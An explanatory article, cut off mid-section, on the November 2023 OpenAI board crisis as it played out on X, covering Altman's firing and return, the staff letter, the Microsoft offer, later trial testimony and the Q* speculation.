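# The OpenAI board crisis on X, 17 to 22 November 2023

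## The firing and the five days that followed, as seen on X

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors said he had not been candid but gave no example. Late on Tuesday 21 November, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

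Much of the dispute took place in public on X, formerly Twitter. Altman posted there, as did OpenAI's president, its new interim chief executive, one of the directors and a large part of the staff. X's owner, Elon Musk, had co-founded OpenAI but left its board in 2018, and by 2023 he ran a competitor, xAI. Musk was among those who wanted to know why the board had acted, Fortune reported (Mollman, 2023).

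### Why four people could dismiss Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Funders committed $1 billion, and the founders planned to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. Computing power cost too much for that plan, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Under the terms it published (OpenAI, 2019), investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their stake for the first round, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The company's first duty was to OpenAI's charter and its mission, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some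 or all of their financial stake".

The directors therefore did not answer to shareholders. Their legal duties were to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an essay from a Columbia Law School blog. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. An investor told Fortune (2023) that the board had not warned investors, and nothing in the structure required it to.

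The bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Four votes were enough in November 2023 because the board had shrunk to six members, from eight in 2019. Several directors had left, often citing conflicts of interest, and the board had not replaced them all. They included the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, the investor Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. If those three had stayed, the board would have had nine members, and a majority would have required five votes. Marissa Mayer, the former chief executive of Yahoo, wrote on X that most companies of OpenAI's size and consequence have boards of 8 to 15.

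Two of the six were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. The other four acted against them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, was the only employee among the four. Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, a question-and-answer website. Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur and a scientist at the RAND Corporation.

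### Friday 17 November

Times here are Pacific. Screenshots of the posts often show Eastern time, which is three hours ahead, so a post from late Sunday night in California can carry Monday's date.

Altman joined a video call at noon and learned from Sutskever that he was out. About half an hour later, OpenAI (2023) published the board's statement on its blog. The board wrote that it had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in doing its job, and that it no longer had confidence in him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job. The board mentioned the mission and thanked Altman for his contributions, but it did not say what he had been less than candid about, or give a date or an incident.

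Microsoft learned of Sam Altman's firing about a minute before the public did, a person familiar with the matter told Axios (*How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president*, 2023).

At 1:46 pm Altman posted for the first time. He wrote, all in lower case, that he had loved his time at OpenAI and above all the people, and that he "will have more to say about what's next later". He did not dispute the accusation, or mention it. Know Your Meme, a website that catalogues internet memes, kept screenshots of this and other posts on a page last updated on 22 November 2023. Altman's had about 24.8 million views by the time of the screenshot. (A view count on X is the number of times the network displayed a post, which is not a count of separate readers.)

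At 4:09 pm Brockman posted the message he had sent to the staff, which included the words "based on today's news, i quit". The screenshot of his post shows 20.3 million views. Three senior researchers also resigned that evening.

The post that shaped the argument most came at 8:42 pm and drew a smaller audience, 7.5 million views in the same set of screenshots. In it Brockman set out what he and Altman knew:

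- On Thursday night Altman got a text from Sutskever asking to talk at noon on Friday. When he joined the call, every director except Brockman was there. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon.
- At 12:19 pm on Friday Brockman got a text from Sutskever asking for a quick call, and at 12:23 pm a link to it. He learned that he was off the board, that he was "vital to the company" and would keep his role, and that Altman was gone. OpenAI published its blog post at around the same time.
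- As far as the two men knew, the rest of the management heard shortly afterwards. Murati had known since the night before.

"We too are still trying to figure out exactly what happened," Brockman wrote. Altman reposted the account. It is one side's version, though its sequence of events matches the board's announcement, and it describes how the firing was carried out, not why. It mentions Sutskever four times, as the person who sent each text and delivered the news, but never names D'Angelo, Toner or McCauley. Anyone who read only this post would have thought Sutskever was behind the firing.

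Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting that afternoon but did not post his defense on X. According to press reports of the meeting, he denied that the firing was a hostile takeover and called it necessary to protect the mission.

### The weekend

On Saturday morning Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent the staff a memo to explain some of what the board had left out. Axios printed it in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Lightcap wrote that, after several conversations with the board, the company's managers could say "definitively" that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or to the company's conduct in finance, business, safety, security or privacy. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

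People on X read Lightcap's memo as clearing Altman. It is good evidence against fraud or a security breach, because the managers had asked the directors about this. It is weaker evidence against the board's actual charge, that Altman had not been candid. Lightcap described a failure between Altman and the board, which is milder than that charge, but nothing in the memo contradicts the board's statement. He was also not neutral, since the same memo complained about how the board had handled the process and told employees that the managers were behind them "1000%".

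Talks about bringing Altman back began the same day. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023), citing The Verge, reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, then wavered and missed a 5 pm Saturday deadline. Employees had planned to resign en masse if the deadline passed, but it was unclear whether any did that night. Tech Brew's *A timeline of OpenAI’s roller-coaster weekend* instead reports a 5 pm Sunday deadline, which Altman set when he went to the company's headquarters to negotiate. There may have been two deadlines, or reporters may have confused the days. Neither deadline was public when it was set. People following on X learned of the negotiations from leaks to reporters and from the heart emojis that employees attached to one of Altman's posts.

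On Sunday Murati and other executives pressed the board to reinstate Altman and resign. Late that night the directors refused and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the video-streaming service Twitch. They told staff in an internal memo that they stood by their decision, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out*, a reprint from the New York Times. Within hours Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman their own research group.

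The board said little beyond that memo. *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that OpenAI declined to answer when reporters asked what the lack of candour had been about. By Wednesday, with the crisis over, Tech Brew reported that the directors still had not given any details beyond their first statement. For five days, the only official explanation of the firing was a single phrase about candour, which left everyone else on X free to supply their own.

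### Shear's post

The board's new appointee gave the fullest public statement of anyone it had briefed, in a long post on X at 1:01 am on Monday 20 November (Shear, 2023). Shear wrote that he had received a call that day, talked to his family, and accepted the role within a few hours. He had left Twitch when his son was born and had been happily avoiding full-time work, but felt a duty to help if he could. He had spent the day talking to the board and a few major partners and listening to employees, and he said the partnership with Microsoft remained strong.

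Then he criticised the people who had just hired him. The process and communications around the removal had been "handled very badly", he wrote, and this had seriously damaged trust. He gave himself 30 days to do three things:

- hire an independent investigator to examine the whole process and write a full report;
- go on talking to employees, partners, investors and customers, and share the main points;
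- rebuild the management team after the departures.

Depending on the results he would make changes, "up to and including pushing strongly for significant governance changes if necessary".

Shear's most quoted lines were in a postscript. He wrote that he had looked into the directors' reasons for removing Altman before he accepted the job. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," he wrote, and "their reasoning was completely different from that". He added that he would not have been crazy enough to take the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

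Shear had heard the reasons from the directors themselves, as almost nobody else posting had, and he had little to gain by protecting Altman. But he was passing on what they had told him in the course of one day, and he did not say what the reasoning was. Several people asked in the replies and got no answer, while he answered a request to restate his position on AI safety with only "It's important." Some readers took the word "specific" to mean that Shear had ruled out a quarrel over a particular model or product, but not a wider loss of trust that touched on safety. The wording allows that reading. It is much harder to square with the idea that the board had acted to stop a dangerous system, because Shear said in the second half of the sentence that the reasons were something else altogether.

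### The return

Shear had a plan for his first 30 days but was in the job for only about three. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever, who also signed, apologised on X for his part in the firing.

Just after 10 pm on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI posted that it had "reached an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive. TRT World's *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reproduces the post with the date 22 November because of the time difference. The new initial board would consist of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to remain. "We are collaborating to figure out the details," OpenAI wrote. It did not explain the firing or withdraw the accusation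 in the post.

Altman answered that everything he had done over the past few days had been "in service of keeping this team and its mission together". Shear posted that he was "deeply pleased by this result" after 72 very intense hours of work (Fortune, 2023).

Altman and Taylor set out the formal terms in messages to the company on 29 November. Murati returned to her old post, and Brockman returned as president. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on the board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and neither Altman nor Brockman rejoined it at this stage. The new directors promised an independent review of what had happened, and in December they chose two lawyers from WilmerHale to carry it out.

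### Musk v. Altman

Much of what is now known about the firing came out through Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit on another subject. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission for profit. The case produced depositions (sworn pretrial testimony), private messages from November 2023, and three weeks of court testimony in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

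Each side attacked the character of the other's leading figure, so the events of 2023 came up repeatedly. Murati testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The exhibits included a text thread, described by GeekWire, in which Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and two other Microsoft executives discussed candidates for a new OpenAI board without any of it appearing on X.

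The verdict did not settle any question about the firing, and the jury was never asked to decide whether the board had good grounds to remove Altman. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late under a three-year statute of limitations, and they did not rule on the merits of his complaint, as Fortune (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding and dismissed the claims the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The witnesses testified under oath, but several had a stake in how the story was told.

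### The explanations that competed

None of this was available in November 2023, and people on X were quick to explain the firing with what they knew. One joke, captioned "The last thing Sam Altman saw", played on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Its screenshot shows 3:45 pm on Friday. If that is Eastern time, as it is for the other posts in the collection, the joke appeared about 15 minutes after the board's announcement and an hour before Altman posted anything.

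It was part of what Fortune (2023) on Saturday called "one leading early theory", that OpenAI's nonprofit origins had clashed with its commercial success. This clash overlapped with a wider split in the industry between "accelerationists" and "doomers". On X, the theory soon became an accusation against effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, part of which gives priority to preventing AI catastrophe. The accusers mostly targeted Toner and McCauley, and many sympathized with effective accelerationism (e/acc), a loose movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

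A related theory was that Sutskever had seen something frightening in the laboratory. People later linked it to Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), the reported name of a research project on mathematical reasoning.

Others suspected D'Angelo. Quora owned Poe, an app on which people could build their own chatbots, and had recently begun to pay them for it. On 6 November Altman had announced a very similar product, custom versions of ChatGPT. A user named Scott Stevenson argued on 20 November, in a post with about 531,000 views, that "not consistently candid" meant that Altman had not warned D'Angelo of the competing launch. D'Angelo did have a conflict of interest, but Stevenson had no evidence that it had driven the decision, and D'Angelo would still have needed three other votes. He was also the only one of the four directors to keep his seat under the final agreement, which would be odd if Altman's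 side had believed the story. Another post that day, with about 336,000 views, copied a comment from the forum Hacker News that traced the firing to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and funder of EA causes with ties to several of the directors. Moskovitz denied it and said the news had surprised him.

Few people on X took up the board's own explanation, that Altman had not been candid with it, because the board gave no example. Altman's supporters concluded from the directors' refusal to explain further that they had no good reason for firing him and that he should come back.

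## The case for Altman's return: heart emojis, the open letter and the Microsoft offer

Altman's supporters based their case on how the directors had behaved, so they did not need to know why the board had fired him. OpenAI employees set out this argument in an open letter to the board on Monday 20 November. The directors had made a serious accusation against Altman, the employees wrote, but despite many requests for specific facts "you have never provided any written evidence". They also said the directors had negotiated in bad faith and had replaced Murati, the board's own choice as interim chief executive, within two days. Until then, the employees argued, OpenAI had never been in a stronger position, and its work on AI safety influenced the rest of the world. They concluded that by putting the company at risk, the directors had also damaged its mission and shown they were not competent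 to oversee it.

This argument holds even if Altman had misled the board, because directors with good reasons can still do great harm by acting on them badly. Shear, whom the directors had just hired, agreed that they had handled the process badly. The complaint about evidence was also fair. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said they would quit otherwise. But the letter gives no reason to think that Altman had been candid, since most of the people who signed it could not see his dealings with the board.

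Investors were more worried about their money. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that Khosla Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Thrive Capital had put hundreds of millions of dollars into a company run by Altman, and that their stakes could become worthless without him. By Monday some OpenAI customers were approaching its rivals Anthropic and Cohere in case the trouble went on, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. Investors were looking for legal ways to force the board to reverse its decision, and one person at a venture fund said a suit could come the next day.

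### Hearts on Saturday night

On Saturday evening, hours after The Verge reported that the board was discussing his return, Altman posted "i love the openai team so much". Many employees reposted it with a heart emoji as their comment. Heath and Davis, in *Turmoil at OpenAI*, report that several sources told The Verge that employees were using the hearts to show the board who would leave to follow Altman to a new company.

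A heart posted on X under an employee's own name reached the directors, the investors and the press, while a private threat to resign would have reached only a manager. Colleagues who were wondering whether to leave saw the hearts too, which mattered because quitting is much less risky if the whole team quits together.

The hearts were ambiguous, though, and posting one didn't commit an employee to resigning. Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor, wrote that night that they had led everyone to assume Altman was coming back, and that it was still unclear what they meant. On Sunday a source close to Altman told The Verge that employees had been showing how many of them would leave with him. Altman was back in the building to negotiate by then, so his side stood to gain if the board read the hearts as a threat.

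That day Altman posted a photo of himself in a visitor's badge at OpenAI's headquarters. After the directors refused to reinstate him, dozens of employees posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023) described as a sign that they were willing to leave. Murati posted it too, and Fortune (2023) reproduced her post with the date 20 November. The board legally controlled OpenAI but could not stop the staff from leaving, which would have left little of the company.

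A few employees were blunter. Brydon Eastman, a member of the technical staff, wrote in a post he later deleted that everyone who had ever asked him for blind trust had been a liar, and that "a chief scientist" should know this best. Eastman and Sutskever both soon signed the open letter.

### The Microsoft offer

Until late on Sunday, employees could threaten to follow Altman, but there was no existing company for them to join. Then Satya Nadella announced on X that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* includes a report of the announcement timestamped 12:17 am Pacific on Monday. Nadella promised the team "the resources needed for their success", and Altman replied, "the mission continues".

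Microsoft's offer made quitting much easier. Employees who left on their own would have had to find new jobs, probably without their colleagues or the huge computing power their research needed. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and, according to the open letter, had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them. On Tuesday Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said publicly that the company would match their pay. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, made a similar offer on X. Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of the AI company Inflection, posted "Come run with us!"

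The directors now risked being left in charge of an almost empty company while its biggest backer employed the people who had built it. Microsoft did not need the directors to give in, since Nadella said in interviews on Monday that he would back Altman at OpenAI or at Microsoft.

It is less clear that the staff would have gone to Microsoft. On Monday its corporate directory listed Altman only as a guest from OpenAI, according to Porter, Heath and Patel in *Turmoil at OpenAI*. By Tuesday they reported that he still wanted his old job and that Nadella no longer seemed sure he would join. Two weeks later, current and former employees told Business Insider that staff had not wanted to work for Microsoft. They thought it slow and bureaucratic and expected to lose money by moving, according to a summary in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). If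 that is right, many who signed the letter hoped they would never have to act on the threat. The directors may have suspected as much. A person with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that on Monday the directors were prepared to find out whether employees would really quit.

### The open letter

The letter mentions the "newly announced Microsoft subsidiary", so the final text was written after Nadella's post. The Information reported on the letter at 6:49 am. Unless people had signed an earlier draft, about 500 of them signed within roughly six and a half hours overnight. WIRED reported that some staff had stayed up all night debating what to do.

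The threat starts gently and then hardens. The signers "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, but two sentences later they will do so "imminently" unless the board meets three demands:

- all current directors resign;
- before they go, they appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd";
- they reinstate Altman and Brockman.

The letter also quoted the board as having told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

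The employees got most of what they asked for, though Hurd did not join the new board and D'Angelo kept his seat.

Murati signed first, Lightcap second and Sutskever twelfth. The names just after Lightcap's included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, and Anna Makanju, the vice president of global affairs.

Published counts of the open letter's signers differ mostly because they were taken at different times. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signers besides Murati, Sutskever and Lightcap, and an early copy of the letter lists 505 names. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, put the staff at 700, which made the early share look larger than it was. A later copy has 667 signatures, including that of another co-founder, John Schulman. WIRED reported that 738 of about 770 employees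 had signed by 2:10 pm Pacific on Monday, and the Financial Times reported 747 of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day.

There is no agreed final number of signatories. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported "at least 725" on Tuesday, which is consistent with the higher figures. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, published in The Verge at the time of the 2026 trial, gives more than 750.

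A missing name did not necessarily mean support for the board. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety research with Sutskever, is not on the 667-name copy, but he posted on X that the directors should resign.

### Sutskever changes sides

Shortly before the letter came out, Sutskever posted on X: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. Within moments, Altman quote-posted this with a heart.

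Sutskever signed the letter, which called for every director to resign, himself included, but he did not say that he would step down. He also endorsed its claim that his own board had never given any written evidence. The Financial Times reported that staff had been pressing him all weekend to change his position. According to Porter and colleagues, the Wall Street Journal reported that he changed his mind after an emotional conversation with Anna Brockman, Greg Brockman's wife. Sutskever had officiated at the couple's civil ceremony in OpenAI's offices in 2019.

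In his post, Sutskever apologized for taking part and for the damage. He did not say that Altman had been candid or that the board had been wrong about him. He could still have believed the accusation and apologized because he saw that the company was about to break up.

Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were still a majority of the board, which had four members with Altman and Brockman gone. But Sutskever had delivered the news of the firing, and the directors could no longer present a united front. Shontell wrote that morning that D'Angelo was probably the next director who might be persuaded.

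### What lay behind the signatures

The signers had a good deal of money at stake. OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer in which Thrive Capital and possibly other investors would buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and employees had not yet been paid. Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Employees had accepted in writing that OpenAI's mission came before their financial stake. The letter's arguments all rest on the mission, and it does not mention the sale.

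The sale is a plausible reason for wanting Altman back quickly, and it probably explains some of the signatures, but it doesn't affect whether the letter's charges were true. Money was also not the only motive, since three senior researchers had resigned on Friday evening, before the letter or Microsoft's offer.

Shontell also wrote that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft the letter. She named neither the firm nor her source, so this is more a lead than an established fact. It fits with a Forbes report from Saturday, relayed by Heath and Davis, that some investors were considering making the board's position untenable through a mass revolt of senior researchers, a lawsuit, and a refusal by Microsoft to provide cloud computing credits. So at least some investors had a staff revolt in mind more than a day before the letter appeared. That makes the letter look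 less spontaneous than it did on X, although an investor's help with the wording could not by itself have persuaded more than 700 people to sign.

Once most of the company had signed, the number of signatures became less informative about what employees thought. The names were public, with the executives at the top, so anyone who didn't sign would be easy to identify and might soon be working for people who had. An employee who saw some merit in the board's position could still sign because the company seemed likely to collapse otherwise.

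Some people who signed the letter may also have distrusted where Altman was taking OpenAI, or come to distrust it later. Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, Ryan Lowe and Anish Tondwalkar are on the 505-name copy. In 2025, after leaving the company, all four signed another open letter, which Fortune reported on, opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure and loosen the nonprofit's control. In November 2023, nearly everyone at OpenAI agreed that they would rather have Altman back than lose the company over a decision nobody had explained to them.

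### What Murati and Altman were texting

At least one signer had heard the explanation. The court record in Musk v. Altman includes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. Field quotes them at length.

Altman asked Murati about the meeting with the board, writing "can you indicate directionally good or bad?" He said Nadella and others were anxious. "Directionally very bad," Murati replied. Altman asked to join, and she told him the board did not want him there. He then wrote, "i'm still willing to just walk away if that helps". Murati answered that the directors were convinced he had to go. "They've walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you," she wrote. They wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and she described Shear as "rando twitch guy".

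(Field puts part of this exchange at around 2:30 am on Monday. By then in California Shear had already introduced himself on X, so the timestamp is probably in Universal Time, which would make it 6:30 pm on Sunday.)

Within hours of these messages, Murati was the first of hundreds of people to sign the letter, whose main charge was that the board had never provided "written evidence". That may have been literally true, if the directors had explained themselves only in conversation. But readers on X took it to mean that the board had given no reasons to anyone, and Murati knew that it had given them to her. She had also supplied some of the complaints about Altman that the directors relied on. The employees who signed below her did not know this, and they had much better grounds to say they had not been told the reasons.

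Altman was also involved in the campaign on his behalf, though on X the employees' letter looked like something the staff had done by themselves. Before the board received the letter, he asked Murati, who would be the first to sign it, whether it was time to send it. She told him it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want him in control of AGI.

Murati was working with Microsoft at the same time. Early on Monday she texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". "For real this time?" he asked. She replied that it seemed so, because Sutskever had "signed our petition". Later that morning she asked Nadella to post a statement soon in support of the whole team, so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk. Since she was writing privately to an ally, this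 is some evidence that she really feared OpenAI would break up.

Toner was much less sympathetic in her testimony. She said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" after the firing and seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced their decision to fire Altman.

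### Whether OpenAI would have fallen apart

Murati answers that she acted to save the company. In testimony played at the trial, she said she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the board for clearer reasons, and that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", Techeconomy reported. She went further on 4 June 2026, in an interview at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not come back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's. The report's quotation from her, however, is about her own part. She said that when she realised the decision could be catastrophic for the company, she felt she had to act quickly, and that OpenAI would probably have broken up if she hadn't.

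In January 2025 Altman made a similar claim about Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and the investor Ron Conway. He said they had worked around the clock on his return and that he was "reasonably confident OpenAI would have fallen apart without their help" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Both of them have an interest in believing this, but independent evidence supports it. Customers were looking at alternatives, rivals were trying to hire the staff, and the planned share sale was in doubt. But employees were reluctant to move to Microsoft, which suggests that some would have stayed, at least for a while, if the board had held out. The people warning about the danger had also created much of it. OpenAI was close to collapse on Monday mainly because its staff had threatened to leave, and Murati was the first to sign the threat. This does not excuse the directors, who were responsible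 for a company that depended on a few hundred specialists, and who fired its chief executive without preparing an explanation that those specialists might accept.

In the 2026 interview, Murati regretted not insisting on fuller information, greater openness and a better-planned handover, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*. When the interviewer asked whether she still trusted Altman, she avoided the question and talked about the lack of checks on the people who run AI companies.

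## The theory that Sutskever had seen a dangerous breakthrough: "What did Ilya see?" and Q*

Altman's supporters took the board's silence to mean that it had no good reason for firing him. Others on X concluded that the directors must know something too alarming to publish. Most of them focused on Sutskever, who had worked with Altman for almost eight years and had not publicly explained why he turned on him. They suspected that he had seen a discovery at OpenAI that frightened him, and had acted before Altman could turn it into a product.

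The theory was plausible. OpenAI's directors answered to a mission about safe AGI, so a frightening discovery could have led them to fire a successful chief executive. Sutskever, the only employee among the four, would probably have heard of one first. He also took the danger seriously. In July 2023 he had started Superalignment, a research programme on keeping very capable AI under human control. Olshansky's *Why was Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* recounts that the programme was to get 20% of the company's computing power and solve the problem within four years. After the firing, Sutskever told staff that it was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit".

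Early press coverage also lent support to the theory. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* that employees had been arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how fast to sell new products and how to limit the harm they might do. On Thursday 16 November, the day before he was fired, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that in the last couple of weeks he had been in the room as OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward".

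*What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk called Sutskever "a good human—smart, good heart" on a podcast on 9 November, eight days before the firing. Musk had persuaded Sutskever to leave Google for OpenAI in 2015 and knew him well. To people who trusted Musk's judgment of him, ambition and spite seemed unlikely motives, which left fear. But Musk was talking about an old recruiting battle and did not yet know of any firing. He also had his own quarrel with Altman.

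All this makes it believable that Sutskever would have acted if he had seen something terrible, but it is much weaker evidence that he had seen any such thing. Executives can fall out over how fast to sell chatbots even if nobody has made a secret discovery. Shear, who had heard the directors' reasons, had already posted on Monday that they were "completely different" from a specific disagreement on safety.

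### When people asked the question

During the crisis the suspicion was still vague. Over the first weekend Musk wrote on X that, given the power and risk of advanced AI, the public should know why the board had taken "such drastic action". He replied "Exactly" to another user who suggested that there might be a "bombshell variable" unknown to the public.

People also searched Sutskever's old posts for clues. By Saturday afternoon at least one user was citing a message he had written in October as if it were from November. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) preserves a correction that a volunteer wrote for X's crowd-sourced fact-checking system.

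The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted the famous wording late on Thursday 23 November, two days after OpenAI announced Altman's return: "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" Musk replied a few hours later, probably on Friday: "Yeah! Something scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam. What was it?" Mollman (2023) records both posts in *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*. It was an odd question from Andreessen, who had often ridiculed people who feared AI.

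He may not have been the first to put it that way, since "Seriously though" sounds like a reply to a joke that was already going round. But Manning's *What did Ilya see?*, a chapter of a later book, dates the phrase's viral spread to soon after Musk's post. By November 2025 The Verge was calling it "the meme seen 'round the world", in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Why Sam Altman Was Booted From OpenAI, According To New Testimony*. The meme spread too late to put pressure on anyone during the five days of the crisis, although people now often remember it as part of them.

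By the time Andreessen asked, Sutskever had apologised for his part in the firing. On Wednesday he had also greeted Altman's return with "There exists no sentence in any language that conveys how happy I am." That would be strange if he believed Altman was about to endanger humanity. He may have been relieved only that the company had survived, but even so, he was not treating its survival under Altman as a disaster.

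### The Reuters story about Q*

The question caught on that Thursday partly because the theory had just gained a name, Q*. Late on Wednesday 22 November, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The story linked the letter to a project with that name.

Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cites two anonymous sources who described the letter and the algorithm as key developments before Altman's removal. They said the letter was one factor in a longer list of grievances, which included selling new advances before understanding the consequences. One of them said that Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students, and that this had made researchers very optimistic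 about its future.

Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who reportedly wrote it did not respond to requests for comment. Reuters also could not verify what Q* could do, and its sources did not say which dangers the letter described.

The sources also relied on a message from Murati to the staff, which was the closest thing in the story to a confirmation from the company. According to an early version of the story, she told employees that the letter had led to the board's decision. In the later version, one source says only that the message acknowledged Q* and a letter, while an OpenAI spokesperson says that Murati alerted staff to certain media stories without commenting on their accuracy.

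The Verge contradicted Reuters the next morning. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that the company's research progress had played no part in the firing. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* points out that this denial came from one source, while Reuters had two.

Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, published ten days after the firing, also reported, citing its own sources, that the board had received no letter about Q*. According to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger the same and added that it was unclear whether anyone had ever written one.

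Some of these sources may be the same people talking to different reporters, so the number of sources is weak evidence. It matters more that the people who denied the story were close to the board. By late November the directors badly needed a respectable reason for firing Altman, and a written warning from their own scientists would have given them one. They had little reason to hide such a warning, unless they feared that confirming a secret project would do even more damage.

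The letter probably never reached the board, but some researchers may still have been worried. Platformer cites an article in The Information which said that Q* had raised concerns among some staff about whether the company had proper safeguards for selling such advanced models. Platformer's own denial covers only "formal communication", which leaves open the possibility that people at OpenAI complained to each other, or even to a director, without writing a letter. But nobody has produced evidence that such a complaint led to the firing, and an OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that it had not.

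(A second letter added to the confusion. An anonymous text that claimed to come from OpenAI staff appeared briefly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and accused Altman and Brockman of "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation". Musk linked to it on X with the comment "These seem like concerns worth investigating." Platformer reported that the board had never received this letter either.)

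### What Q* was

When The Verge asked Altman about Q* after his return, he called it an "unfortunate leak" and declined to say more. The Decoder reasonably took this as indirect confirmation that the project existed, since he could have dismissed an invented story. His answer did not confirm the letter, the danger, or any connection with his firing.

The Information published the most careful description of the project at the time. Palazzolo wrote in *Why OpenAI’s Breakthrough Isn’t a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI* that the breakthrough had let senior researchers build a model that could solve math problems it had not seen before.

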